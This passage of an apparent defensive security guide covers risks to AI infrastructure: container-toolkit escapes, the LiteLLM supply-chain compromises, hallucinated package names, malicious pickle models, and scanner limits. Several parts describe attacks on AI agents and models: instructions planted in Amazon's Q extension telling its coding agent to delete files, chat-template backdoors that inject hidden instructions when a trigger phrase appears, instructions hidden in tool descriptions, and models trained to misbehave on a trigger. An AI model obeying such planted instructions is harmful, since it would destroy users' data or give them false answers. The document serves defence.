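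Wiz reported one such flaw, CVE-2024-0132, to NVIDIA in September 2024. The toolkit checked a location in the container's files and used it slightly later. A malicious image could change the location between the two steps and gain access to the host's files, which was enough to take over the machine. NVIDIA released a fix within the month, but it was incomplete and a second fix was needed. Wiz later said the flaw was exploitable at several cloud providers. In some cases an attacker could have taken over an entire Kubernetes cluster shared by many customers.

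The second flaw, CVE-2025-23266, was in a setup program that ran with host privileges but accepted some settings from the container image. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* explains that an attacker could use those settings to make the program run malicious code. These accounts describe researchers' demonstrations and do not report thefts from real customers.

NVIDIA disclosed another serious flaw in the toolkit, CVE-2026-24260, on 1 July 2026. Like the 2024 flaw, it involves a gap between checking something and using it. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) says an attacker might run code and gain higher privileges, but does not explicitly call the flaw a container escape. OffSeq had found no reports of exploitation by 13 November.

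| Flaw | Published | Toolkit version with the fix |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | September 2024 | 1.16.2, incomplete |
| CVE-2025-23359, which bypasses that fix | 2025 | 1.17.4 |
| CVE-2025-23266 | July 2025 | 1.17.8 |
| CVE-2026-24260 | July 2026 | 1.19.1 |

Administrators should check the toolkit's version on each host, because secondary records can mislead. OffSeq lists no fix for the 2026 flaw, but Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* lists one in version 1.19.1, and AWS's *ALAS2023NVIDIA-2026-297* (2026) announced an update for Amazon Linux on 20 July. The attack arrives inside a container image, so a host with no public address is still at risk if someone runs a tampered image on it. Scanning from the internet therefore won't help administrators decide which hosts are urgent.

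### Choosing the isolation and paying for it

Wiz concludes that containers should never be the only barrier between customers, and recommends adding a stronger barrier, such as virtual machines. Each virtual machine has its own kernel, so an attacker who escapes from a container inside one still has to break out of the virtual machine. A lighter sandbox may not be enough, because Wiz found that the 2024 flaw also affected gVisor, Google's software for isolating containers more strictly.

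Virtual machines start more slowly than containers, use some extra memory, and make it harder to share a GPU. The simplest arrangement gives a whole GPU to one virtual machine, and the GPU sits idle whenever that customer has no work. Providers usually pass this cost on to customers. Virtual machines are still worth the extra cost for a service that runs strangers' containers, since three serious flaws in under two years make another one likely.

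The appliance firm can ask its provider whether other customers' containers share a kernel with its own. If they do, the firm can pay more for a virtual machine or a whole physical machine. Containers may be enough to isolate the firm's own programs from each other, as long as it does not run an experimental image from the internet on the same host as the production model.

| Measure | What can still go wrong | Cost |
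|---|---|---|
| Private network for SSH, notebooks and dashboards | An infected laptop, a malicious web page or a bad package gets inside | Staff need a VPN |
| A minimal role for each program | An intruder uses whatever the role permits | Jobs fail until someone finds every permission they need |
| No access to the metadata service from containers | An intruder steals credentials stored in the container | Programs that used the host's role need their own |
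| A separate virtual machine for each customer | The virtual machine software has a flaw of its own | Slower starts and idle GPUs |

Blocking the metadata service is most useful where several containers share a host. Without the block, a notebook container might obtain the role meant for the inference server. Amazon lets administrators limit how far the service's replies travel, so that they reach the host but not containers on a separate internal network. This limit does not work for containers that use the host's network directly. On Kubernetes, administrators can block pods from using the host's identity and give each pod its own, except for pods that never call cloud services, which don't need one.

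Leaving these choices to each team works badly, as the Ray attacks showed. Red Hat now builds network restrictions for Ray into its OpenShift AI platform, so a data scientist who starts a cluster gets them by default. A smaller firm can do something similar with one approved template for GPU hosts. The template should specify no public address, a narrow role and the current toolkit version, and someone has to keep it up to date.

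## Vetting software packages, build systems and agent tools

A GPU host with no public address still runs whatever software its owner installs. In the Azure case, the attacker got credentials through a malicious package, without needing a known flaw. Gateways and training jobs are attractive targets for such attacks because they keep valuable keys on the same machines as dozens of packages written by strangers.

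### What a publisher can do with an installed package

A software package is an archive of code that someone else wrote. The code may run during installation or when a program first loads the package, and it normally has all the permissions of the user or program that started it. Python has no setting that lets a package format text but stops it reading files. If the appliance firm installs a package on its gateway, the publisher could therefore use code in that version, or in any later version the firm installs, to read the keys to both commercial models.

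Installing a package also installs the packages it depends on, so a firm can install software it never chose to use. LiteLLM's founders, Dholakia and Jaffer, warn that people could have received a malicious LiteLLM release in March 2026 through an agent framework or an MCP server that depends on LiteLLM.

Using fewer dependencies reduces this risk. In May 2026 attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript, and two on PyPI. One of the PyPI packages was the one that the French company Mistral provides for calling its models. LiteLLM was unaffected because its gateway calls Mistral's API directly instead of loading that package. Writing code to replace a package takes more work, so a firm would do this only for simple tasks.

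### Look-alike and invented names

Most malware on PyPI arrives in new packages, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). These packages often have names one typo away from a popular package's name. People create 700 to 800 new projects on PyPI every day, too many for its staff to review by hand.

A package can also have the right name but come from the wrong place. PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, kept one component of its nightly test version on its own server. In December 2022, someone registered the same name on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages, and the installer downloaded the public copy instead. For about five days, people who used that installer to get the nightly version on Linux also got code that collected files and keys from their machines. A firm with private packages should register their names on the public registry too, or set its installer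 to use only the firm's own server.

Coding models are another source of wrong names, because they sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. An attacker can collect these names, register one and wait for a developer or a coding agent to install it. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen and colleagues (2025) had 16 models write 576,000 Python and JavaScript code samples. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages that commercial models recommended did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. The researchers also took a sample of the prompts that had produced an invented name and reran each one ten times. In 43% of cases the same name came back every time, so an attacker could predict which names to register.

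These percentages measure how often models made the mistake, not how often anyone installed malware as a result. The tested models are also old, and a current agent can look up a name before recommending it. But a lookup only shows that a package exists, which doesn't help once an attacker has registered the name. The developer should check who publishes the package, how old it is and whether the project's own website links to it.

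### Hijacked projects

Attackers can take over an established project by stealing a maintainer's login or a publishing token, or by breaking into the build system, the automated service that turns source code into a finished package. They then don't need to trick anyone with a misleading package name.

Ultralytics, a popular package for image recognition, suffered both kinds of attack in December 2024. The attackers proposed a change to the project with commands hidden in its branch name, the label for a separate line of work. The build system ran the commands, and the project's normal release process then published versions with a cryptocurrency miner inside. After the maintainers removed these versions, the attackers used a publishing token to upload two more. PyPI now advises projects to avoid builds that outsiders can trigger with text they control, such as titles and branch names.

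### Agent tools and editor extensions

An agent tool or an editor extension can be harmless for months and turn malicious once people depend on it. Many of these tools and extensions install updates automatically, so users may never reconsider whether to trust them. In September 2025 the security company Koi reported that the first 15 versions of postmark-mcp, an unofficial MCP server for sending email, worked as advertised, but the next one secretly sent its author a copy of every message.

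An attacker can also tamper with a tool's official release. In July 2025 an outsider used a poorly restricted token in a build system to add code to Amazon's Q extension for the editor VS Code. The code contained instructions for the extension's coding agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon missed the change in its own review and released it to users in version 1.84.0, which it later withdrew. The company said a mistake in the added code stopped it from running.

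### The LiteLLM compromise of 24 March 2026

The attack on LiteLLM began with Trivy, a free scanner that many projects run during each build to look for known flaws. On 19 March a hacking group, TeamPCP, took over one of Trivy's service accounts and published a malicious version, according to BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*. The group also changed 75 of the 76 version labels on the add-on that runs Trivy in GitHub's build service, so projects that asked for an older version by its label got the malicious one.

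LiteLLM's build pipeline did not pin Trivy to a specific version. When the pipeline ran the scanner on 24 March, malware in the scanner stole the pipeline's PyPI publishing token, as Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* explains. Snyk says the theft happened in GitHub's build service, while BoostSecurity says it happened in CircleCI. In either case, the scanner could read the publishing token, although it needed access only to the code.

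The attackers used the token to upload two releases directly to PyPI, without changing LiteLLM's public source code. Version 1.82.7 appeared at 10:39 UTC with malicious code in the gateway program. Version 1.82.8 followed 13 minutes later and added a file that Python reads whenever it starts, so the malware could run even on a machine where nobody had opened LiteLLM. It searched for SSH keys, cloud credentials, Kubernetes tokens, database passwords and API keys, and sent them to an internet address that looked like one of LiteLLM's.

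Because of a mistake in the malware, its startup file launched another copy of Python, which read the same file and launched another, until the machine crashed. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* reports that this led researchers at the company FutureSearch to discover the problem at 11:48 UTC. Willison (2026), a software developer, describes how Callum McMahon used Anthropic's Claude to confirm it with a fresh download in an isolated container. Claude also suggested where to report it.

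Trend Micro's *Your AI stack just handed over your root keys* argues that the malware would still be stealing secrets without the mistake that caused the crash. The crash clearly helped expose the malware, but this claim is probably exaggerated. The same theft of credentials through Trivy led to malicious releases of another package, telnyx, and PyPI received the first report about those within two hours. PyPI's account mentions no crash, though researchers may already have been on alert.

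At 12:44 UTC the attackers flooded the GitHub page where people were discussing the malware, and used hijacked maintainer accounts to close the discussion. A firm that checked only the project's own page for warnings could have thought the problem was settled. LiteLLM stopped all releases, rebuilt its pipeline and published a clean version, 1.83.0, by 30 March.

### How long the files were available

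PyPI reports that 2 hours and 32 minutes passed between the upload of the two releases and their quarantine, which stopped people from downloading them. Dholakia and Jaffer say the releases were available for about 40 minutes, but PyPI is the better source because it carried out the quarantine.

Other recorded times also fit PyPI's figure but not LiteLLM's. A 40-minute window would have ended at 11:19, almost half an hour before FutureSearch noticed its crash. PyPI received its first report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, at about 11:58, and its figure would put the quarantine at about 13:11. A later post by LiteLLM's founders, *Security Townhall Updates*, repeats the 40-minute figure but adds that PyPI had deleted the files by 16:00. The founders' advice to users covers the whole period up to 16:00, and a firm should check its records for the same period.

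The estimate of how many people downloaded the malware depends on how long it was available. Mozilla.ai's *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* puts LiteLLM's downloads at over 95 million a month, or about 2,200 a minute. At that rate, people would have downloaded at most about 88,000 copies in 40 minutes, but PyPI recorded more than 119,000.

Over the full 152 minutes, the same rate would give about 334,000 downloads. The real number was lower because many users had set their installers to fetch a specific older version. PyPI uses a slightly lower normal rate, about 1,700 a minute, and estimates that 40% to 50% of installations fetched the newest release.

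### Victims and arrests

The number of victims could be lower or higher than the 119,000 downloads. An automated build may download the same package dozens of times a day, and security companies download copies to study. Some copies will have gone to machines with no secrets or no way to send them out. But a firm could have downloaded the package once, built it into a container image and started that image on a hundred machines.

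In August 2026, Australian police charged two men from the Perth area with a combined 14 offences over their alleged part in TeamPCP. Investigators estimate that the group exposed more than 500,000 credentials and compromised more than 1,000 organisations (Martin, 2026, *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree*). These figures cover everything the group did from March onwards, including the attacks on Trivy and many other packages. Dividing the number of credentials by LiteLLM's downloads would be meaningless, because the total includes those other attacks and a single developer's laptop can hold several dozen credentials.

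Ofonagoro (2026), in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*, writes that 2,500 organisations "may have" been exposed through LiteLLM alone, which is more than the police report for the entire campaign. The two figures do not necessarily conflict, since the police figure is a minimum and Ofonagoro's covers possible exposure. Neither figure measures how many organisations lost something. Martin names the European Commission and GitHub among the campaign's victims, but does not say that the attackers reached either through LiteLLM.

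The arrests may not end the attacks. *Australian police arrest two men accused of widespread open-source software hacking* (Vicens, 2026) quotes a Google analyst who describes TeamPCP as a "peer community" of skilled individuals rather than a unified group. Some of the businesses TeamPCP attacked later faced extortion, so stolen credentials can cause harm long after the malware is gone. Trend Micro says the campaign did not specifically target AI systems, but reached LiteLLM because attacks on developers' tools spread from one project to the next.

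### The second LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM strengthened its release process after March, but attackers still got a malicious version through it on 21 October. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to May, when a LiteLLM developer mistakenly published a settings file containing the master key to an internal system for running agents. The company noticed, removed the file and put the key on a list for revocation, but nobody revoked it.

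An intruder used the key 136 days later, on 10 October. The agents needed to propose code changes, so the agent system held a GitHub token that belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. A token limited to proposing changes would have been enough. The stolen token gave the intruder control of every repository, and GitHub did not require a second login step because the token had already passed it.

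The intruder then ran build jobs that copied other secrets, including the tokens of two engineers. LiteLLM's release settings required approvals the intruder could not get, so they used the owner's token to turn that requirement off. Publishing a release normally also needed approval from an account locked to one device in LiteLLM's office, but that week the company had let any two engineers publish so that it could release fixes more often. The intruder started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. Wang points out that the owner's token could have removed the stricter rule anyway.

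LiteLLM's own pipeline therefore built, signed and published the malware. The signature was genuine, so a user who checked it would have found nothing wrong. A signature shows which system produced a file, and the attacker was using that system. GCVE's *MAL-2026-2144 (PYSEC-2026-2)* (2026) records that the malicious files were missing from the public source code for the same version, so anyone who compared the package with the source code could have noticed the difference.

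The release reached PyPI at about 11:40 UTC, and LiteLLM froze it there at 13:23. The container images stayed up for another hour because staff had to wake the people with access to that registry. Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models stolen Amazon credentials could reach, probably for LLMjacking. As of late October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach from this release.

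The download rate was roughly 480 a minute, compared with 780 in March. More users may have pinned their package versions after the first attack, but the lower rate is weak evidence of this because PyPI counted the March downloads and Wiz the October ones, possibly by different methods.

### Fixing versions and checksums

A firm can avoid most surprise releases by pinning its packages, which means naming the exact version of each one. It should also record a checksum for each package file, a short value calculated from the file's contents. If someone replaces the file, the checksum no longer matches and the installer rejects it. According to PyPI, `pip freeze`, which many developers use to pin packages, records versions but not checksums.

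The risk of not pinning package versions depends on how often a job installs the newest release. In March the malware was available for 152 minutes. A job that ran every hour would certainly have installed it. A daily job at a random time had an 11% chance of installing it, a weekly job 1.5% and a monthly job 0.35%. The appliance firm's monthly training run was therefore unlikely to be affected, but its developers probably run test builds many times a day on machines that also hold keys.

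The list must cover the build tools and the packages that other packages bring in. Whoever controls a project can move a version label to different code, as the attack on Trivy showed, so labels are not enough to identify build tools. PyPI recommends referring to code by its commit hash, a checksum that changes whenever the code does. The March attack did not affect LiteLLM's official container image because the image's dependencies were pinned.

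But a pinned version isn't necessarily safe. Someone who updated the pin to 1.82.8 on 24 March would have recorded its checksum and installed the malware on every machine. Pinned versions also go out of date, so the firm has to set aside time to update them.

### Comparing the defences

A waiting period, which PyPI calls a dependency cooldown, makes the installer ignore any release newer than a set age, such as three days. The installer uv already had this setting in April 2026, and PyPI expected pip, the standard Python installer, to add it that month. A three-day wait would have been long enough to avoid both LiteLLM attacks and the one on telnyx, a package that PyPI quarantined after 3 hours and 42 minutes.

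A waiting period gives researchers more time to find malware, since they scan new packages without using them. Reports from trusted researchers triggered the telnyx quarantine automatically. But FutureSearch found the malware in March only because someone there had installed it, and discoveries like that would be lost if everyone waited. Waiting also does nothing against malware that researchers miss, and a tool that quietly copies emails is harder to notice than one that crashes the computer.

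Other defences depend on the publisher. With Trusted Publishers, PyPI checks that a request comes from the project's approved build process and issues a token that soon expires, so the project does not keep a permanent publishing token. An isolated build runs each step separately and gives it only the secrets it needs, so a scanner cannot read the publishing credentials. The two work best together, because malware inside the publishing step could still request a short-lived token and use it at once.

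| Defence | Attack in March | Attack in October | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinned versions with checksums | Blocks it | Blocks it | The firm updates to a bad version |
| Three-day wait | Blocks it | Blocks it | Nobody finds the malware in time |
| Publishing without permanent tokens | Leaves no permanent token to steal | Does not help | The attacker controls the build process |
| Isolated build steps | Keep the token away from the scanner | Do not help | An owner's account can switch them off |
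| Comparing the package with its source | Reveals the added code | Reveals the added code | The malware is in the source too |

The appliance firm can apply the first, second and last of these itself. Comparing a package with its source takes the most work, since a finished package often contains files that differ for harmless reasons. It makes sense for a few packages that handle keys, such as the gateway. Mozilla.ai recommends both this comparison and a private mirror, a copy of approved packages that the firm's machines use instead of PyPI. Mozilla.ai offers a product that competes with LiteLLM, but its advice applies equally to its own packages.

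For the remaining two, the firm can only ask how a project publishes its releases or look at the evidence PyPI displays. LiteLLM adopted Trusted Publishers after March, but the October attack succeeded anyway. A good release process is a reason to prefer one package over another, but the firm still needs to pin the package it chooses.

### Waiting and urgent patching

A waiting period before installing a new release is dangerous when the release fixes a serious flaw. Attacks can begin within hours of the flaw's disclosure, as they did on Sysdig's decoys, so a firm that waits three days could be attacked before it installs the fix.

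As with gateways, the usual answer is to let only security fixes skip the wait. Dependabot and Renovate, two tools that propose package updates, do this by default, and PyPI advises combining a wait with a scanner that identifies urgent fixes. But attackers can describe a malicious release as a fix. The October malware appeared in a week when LiteLLM was publishing fixes unusually often, so users had good reason to update quickly. An attacker who controls a project's GitHub account could probably also publish a false advisory. The firm should look for confirmation from outside the project, such as from the researcher who reported the flaw.

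An urgent fix also does not have to go straight onto the production gateway. The firm can first:

- block the vulnerable function, using one of the stopgaps for gateways, to gain a few hours;
- choose the exact version that the advisory names, not whatever is newest;
- run it on a test machine with no real keys, and watch for unexpected outgoing connections;
- compare it with the public source code if the package handles keys.

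Even an hour of testing might have exposed the March release, because it could crash a machine, but malware can also stay inactive until it finds something worth stealing. Waiting to update is usually safer for a server that nobody outside can reach, but if a server is on the public internet and has a flaw that attackers are already using, the firm should install the fix after the short test.

LiteLLM (2026) is trying a different solution, because a public fix can show attackers how to exploit the flaw. It now sends fixes for the most severe flaws to a private registry before publishing them. This gives organisations with access time to test a release before the flaw becomes public, but everyone else may have to wait longer for the fix. The scheme also fails if an attacker obtains the private version and compares it with the public one.

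### Approving tools and limiting what they can reach

The same precautions apply to agent tools and editor extensions, but firms apply them less often because employees can usually install these themselves. TeamPCP's campaign reached OpenVSX, a registry of editor extensions, among other places. Setup instructions for MCP servers often use a command that fetches the newest version every time the tool starts. The firm should change the command to fetch a fixed version, turn off automatic updates for extensions that can run code, and keep a list of approved extensions. Someone has to review requests quickly, or developers will go around the list.

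Reviewers should check what a tool can do each time it is updated. If a new version of an email tool contacts an unfamiliar server, they should find out why, even if the tool's description has not changed. They should also read the description, because the model reads it and may follow instructions in it.

Review will miss some malware, so the firm should limit what a bad package or tool can reach. A build machine that tests code doesn't need the gateway's keys, and an email tool doesn't need the developer's SSH keys. The outbound restrictions recommended for gateways can also stop a malicious package from sending secrets out.

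If a machine installed a malicious release, removing the package is not enough. The March malware may have left its startup file behind, and the October malware let the attacker run further code later. Dholakia and Jaffer advise treating every credential on an affected machine as stolen. The firm should also search its saved container images and its private mirror, because PyPI's quarantine does not remove copies already made.

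## Checking model files and container images before loading them

Besides software packages, the appliance firm's monthly training run downloads a base model from a hub and a container image from a registry. Either can contain code that runs as soon as the firm loads it. Scanners miss some malicious files, so the firm also has to choose safer formats and test new models where they can do no harm.

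### How a pickle file runs code

Pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, stores each object as instructions for rebuilding it. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that Python follows these instructions in order. Most do routine work, such as adding a number to a list. Others import a function by name, call it with values from the file, or change an object that already exists in the program.

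Ordinary models saved with pickle need to call functions when they load, for example to turn raw bytes into a table of weights. But pickle lets a file call almost any function that Python can import, including functions that run operating system commands. An attacker can add a call to one of these, and it will run with the permissions of the program that loads the file. The model may then answer questions normally, so the user has no reason to suspect anything.

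PyTorch saves models with pickle, usually inside a ZIP archive. Rapid7's *From .pth to p0wned* describes PyTorch files on Hugging Face that ran system commands when someone loaded them.

Safetensors, which Hugging Face released in 2022, avoids this problem by storing only the weights and a description of their layout, such as the name, size and position of each block. The loader copies the numbers into memory, and the format has no instruction for calling a function. The code that uses the weights has to come from somewhere else, usually an established library.

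### What a safe weight format does not cover

Some models have designs that the standard libraries don't support, so their publishers supply Python files with the weights. Hugging Face's Transformers library runs these files only if the user turns on the `trust_remote_code` option. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) found custom code in 36,697 Hugging Face repositories (1.74% of the total) and in about 45,000 across five hubs. None of the hubs isolates this code when it runs. Some developers wrongly believed that the option only lets the library read a model's description.

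The researchers searched the code for known malware patterns, but most of the matches were harmless file types. Their study therefore shows how many models require this trust, but not how many are malicious. A firm that needs such a model should read the code and pin the exact revision it reviewed, because the publisher can change the files later.

Chat templates are easier to overlook. A chat template is a small program that arranges a conversation in the layout the model learned during training, and the inference server runs it on every request. GGUF, a common format for models that people run on their own machines, keeps the template in the same file as the weights. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) altered templates to add hidden instructions to the model's input whenever a user's message contained a chosen phrase. Across 18 models, the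 phrase cut factual accuracy from 90% to 15% on average, while questions without it got normal answers. Hugging Face's scanners did not flag the altered files.

An older flaw in llama-cpp-python, CVE-2024-34359, let a template run code on the server. Version 0.2.72 fixed it, but a template can still add instructions for the model. The best defence is to compare the template with the one in the original publisher's repository. Fogel and colleagues counted only 3,130 different templates in about 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face, so a template that appears nowhere else is worth inspecting closely. A firm that customises its templates should compare them with its own approved copies instead.

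The program that reads the file can also have flaws. Keras, another machine learning library, describes models in JSON, a format that holds only data. But Keras used that data to decide which Python functions to import and call. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) reports six flaws in Keras and Skops, a library for sharing models, that let a malicious file run code. Keras fixed the first, CVE-2025-1550, in version 3.9, but the researchers bypassed the fix by using functions inside Keras itself. They also found that Keras's "safe mode" had no effect on an older file format, which Keras corrected in version 3.11.3.

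The name "safe mode" seems to reassure people too much. In a survey of 53 people who had loaded or shared models, 83% worried about malicious code when safe mode was off and only 15% when it was on. Google's security team told the researchers not to rely on safe mode. The memory leak in Ollama likewise came from a fault in the program that read the model file, so a firm has to update its loading software whatever format it chooses.

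### How many models still use pickle

*PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found pickle files in 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads in March 2025. Qin and colleagues found them in only 9.3% of 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the second study left out older models, many of which people still use. Kellas and colleagues also identified pickle by file extension, while Qin and colleagues checked uncertain files and ruled out 580 that did not need pickle. Even so, the results suggest that publishers of new models increasingly choose other formats.

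Repositories with pickle files had 2.1 billion monthly downloads in March 2025. Most of those downloads were from repositories that also offered safetensors, but over 400 million were from repositories that offered only pickle. Users can often avoid pickle by choosing the safetensors file, although a program may use the pickle copy if nobody specifies a format.

### How many malicious models researchers found

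Ali and Case scanned 145,000 models uploaded to three hubs between 25 March and 5 May 2026 (*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, 2026). Of these, 41 were malicious, all among the 105,000 from Hugging Face, a rate of about one in 2,600. One opened a remote command line for the attacker and was downloaded 108 times in the three days before the researchers detected it. Another collected information about the computer and sent it out. Ali and Case describe only these two as real-world malware, so some of the other 39 may have been tests or demonstrations.

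They also cite an earlier study, MalHug, that found 91 malicious models among more than 705,000. By April 2025, the security company Protect AI had reported "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 models across 1.41 million repositories, according to Digregorio and colleagues. That is nearly 4%, about a hundred times the rate that Ali and Case found on Hugging Face. But the Protect AI figure counts scanner warnings, which harmless models with certain features also trigger, so it is a poor estimate of how many models are malicious.

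Even the lower rates don't measure a firm's chance of downloading malware. A firm that downloads only from well-known publishers probably faces a lower risk than one that tries whatever appears in a search, but attackers can also hijack a popular account.

### False alarms and misses

Hugging Face runs several scanners on uploaded files and shows the results. Qin and colleagues examined 8,859 pickle files with scan results, of which Hugging Face had labelled 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". They inspected the 21 by hand and found nothing malicious. Most were image recognition models that used a function attackers also use. If a third of files carry a "caution" label, users will probably learn to ignore it.

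Qin and colleagues also ran three scanners on those 21 files and on 685 harmless ones without a usable Hugging Face result. In *Beyond F1* (2026), Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues built artificial files to compare scanners at eBay. The table combines their results with the share of the 41 malicious models that each scanner caught. The false alarm rates exclude files that a scanner could not finish checking.

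| Scanner | Malicious models caught (Ali and Case) | False alarms, real files (Qin and colleagues) | False alarms, artificial files (Lan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 29% | 4.2% | 0% |
| PickleScan | 56% | 25.4% | Not tested |
| Fickling | 80% | 99.6% | 100% |
| ModelAudit | 93% | Not tested | 92.3% |

Fickling and ModelAudit caught the most malicious models, but both raised false alarms on more than 90% of the harmless files they checked. False alarms may be less common in everyday use, because both sets of harmless files included many that were likely to trigger them. The detection rates may be too high, because they cover only the 41 malicious models that Ali and Case's own tool had detected.

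In the eBay test, ModelScan returned a verdict on only 49.6% of the groups of files with a known answer and failed to finish on 48 of the 70 malicious groups, so its lack of false alarms is also less impressive than it looks. A firm's download process should treat an unfinished scan as a failure. Hugging Face did not always do so. When Digregorio and colleagues uploaded malicious Skops files, the site labelled the files "Safe" even though none of its scanners supported the format.

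Results on old samples can mislead. ModelScan caught 75 of 84 malicious files (89%) in Kellas and colleagues' test, but only 29% of those from 2026. The files differed in many ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that attackers have learned to avoid the scanner. But they could easily do so, because anyone can run a public scanner on a file before uploading it.

### Why lists of forbidden functions miss cases

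Many scanners compare the functions in a file with a list of dangerous ones. Python and its libraries offer so many ways to run a command or open a file that nobody can list them all, and new library versions add more. Some functions on the list also have legitimate uses, so a longer list causes more false alarms.

The scanner also has to read the file the same way as the program that loads it. In January 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported two malicious models on Hugging Face that PickleScan had missed. CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles* says PickleScan probably missed them because of an unusual compression format, and that it also had trouble with damaged pickle files. PickleScan checked that a file was valid before looking for malicious code, but Python runs each instruction as it reads it, so code near the start of a damaged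 file can run before Python reaches the damage.

A list of permitted functions is stricter. PyTorch's restricted loader, the default since version 2.6, refuses any function outside such a list. In Kellas and colleagues' test, it blocked all 84 malicious files but also refused 95 of 252 harmless ones. Some libraries turn it off so that their models will load, and users may not know this. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) reports an attack that bypasses the restricted loader, so an untrusted pickle file still needs isolation.

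Ali and Case's tool instead runs the model and records the system calls it makes. The tool takes 12.3 seconds for a typical model, and it caught all 29 published evasion methods they tried. It can still miss code that runs only on a particular date or in response to a particular input.

### Replacing an image in a container registry

A container registry stores each image under a name and a tag, such as a version number or "latest". As with the version labels in the Trivy attack, anyone with write access can usually move a tag to a different image. An attacker can add malicious code to the real image and upload it under the same name and tag. The next server that fetches the image by name will run the attacker's version, and the service may appear to work normally. Servers that already hold a copy may keep using the old image, so the attack may affect only some of a firm's machines.

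An attacker can get write access to a container registry by stealing credentials from a build job or by finding a registry that requires none. Trend Micro found over 8,000 container registries exposed to the internet, twice as many as in 2023, and reports that 70% of them let anyone write to them. The registries contained 1,453 AI models. These figures do not show how many images or models had been replaced.

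Trend Micro contributed a case study to MITRE ATLAS, AML.CS0028, in which an attacker uses a supply chain compromise to poison a model running in a cloud container. The company describes the case in one place as based on a real attack and in another as a scenario that could happen. The second description better fits MITRE's "demonstrated" grade for attacks through container registries.

To prevent an attacker from replacing an image, the firm should keep its registry on a private network and require a login. The build system needs permission to write, but the GPU hosts only need to read. Many registries can also forbid the reuse of a tag. The hosts should fetch each image by its digest, a checksum of the image, instead of by its tag. Fetching by digest doesn't help if the attacker can also edit the deployment settings that contain the digest, or if the image was already malicious when the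 firm approved it.

### What a signature adds

A signature shows who approved a file, which a checksum alone does not. *Sentry* (2025) describes Sigstore, a widely used signing system that checks the signer's identity through an existing login service and records each signature in a public log. Whoever checks the file needs to know which identity to expect, since an attacker can sign a file under a different one.

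*Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) explains that a newer standard, OpenSSF Model Signing, applies signing to a whole folder of model files. NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue this way, but users generally still have to set up the signature check themselves. On Kubernetes, an add-on can check the signature before the model's container starts.

A signature protects only the files it covers. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) points out that publishers often sign the weights or the container image but leave out templates and settings, which an attacker can then change. Signing all of these files together and checking the signature when the model runs closes this gap.

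The firm may also run a different file from the one the publisher signed. Many people use quantized models, which store the weights with less precision to save memory. Fogel and colleagues note that developers usually publish full-precision weights, while volunteers make the smaller GGUF versions. The developer's signature does not cover the GGUF versions, a problem that *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) calls a "verifiability gap". The firm can avoid relying on a volunteer by checking the original weights and quantizing them itself, which takes some computing time and a machine with enough memory.

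### Accepting an outside model

The appliance firm should have one procedure for every outside model, including new versions of models it already uses:

1. Find the model through the developer's own website and check the account name on the hub. Siddiq and colleagues note that Hugging Face's verified badge confirms an organisation's identity but does not mean that anyone has audited its models.
2. Choose safetensors where possible, and download only the files the model needs. Leave `trust_remote_code` off unless someone has reviewed the code, and compare any chat template with the original.
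3. Record a checksum for every file, and compare it with one from the publisher if available. A checksum from the same page as the file gives little protection against someone who has taken over the account.
4. Check the signature if there is one, including the signer's identity and the list of files it covers.
5. Scan the files with a tool that supports their format. Investigate warnings, and reject any file that the scanner could not finish checking.
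6. Load the model on a disposable virtual machine with no network connection, no credentials and no access to the cloud's metadata service. Ask it some typical questions, and look for unexpected programs or attempts to connect to the internet.
7. Copy the approved files to an internal store that servers can read but not change, and let production machines load models only from there.

If a model comes only as a pickle file, the firm can load it on the isolated machine, save the weights as safetensors and discard the original, so that production servers never open it. This works when a trusted library already has the code for the model's design. The firm should treat everything on the isolated machine as untrusted, so it should copy out only the new weights and check that they are a valid safetensors file.

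Malicious code may do nothing during an isolated test because it needs a network connection or some other trigger that the test doesn't provide. The production server should therefore keep restricting outbound connections and limiting cloud permissions even after a model passes.

Many models will need only a few of these checks, but a pickle file with custom code from an unknown publisher could take an engineer days to review. Rejecting such a model and choosing another is often faster. If staff need to try unusual models quickly, the firm can give them an isolated machine for experiments and require the full procedure only before production use.

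### Models trained to misbehave

These checks can't establish that a model's answers are trustworthy. Someone can train a model to behave normally until a certain phrase appears, then give false answers or write insecure code. The harmful behaviour is in the weights, so the file can be a valid safetensors file with no code in it. A scanner would find nothing to flag, and a signature would show only who published the file.

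The isolated test might reveal such behaviour if a tester happened to use the right phrase, but there are far too many possible phrases to try. Testing the model on the firm's own tasks can still find more obvious faults. The firm can also limit the harm by restricting what the model's output can do, for example by requiring a person to approve large refunds. An attacker can also cause this kind of behaviour without publishing a model, by poisoning the data that the firm uses to train its own.

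## Guarding the data pipeline

The appliance firm takes in new data every day from customers, staff and its labelling contractor. An attacker can exploit this in three quite different ways:

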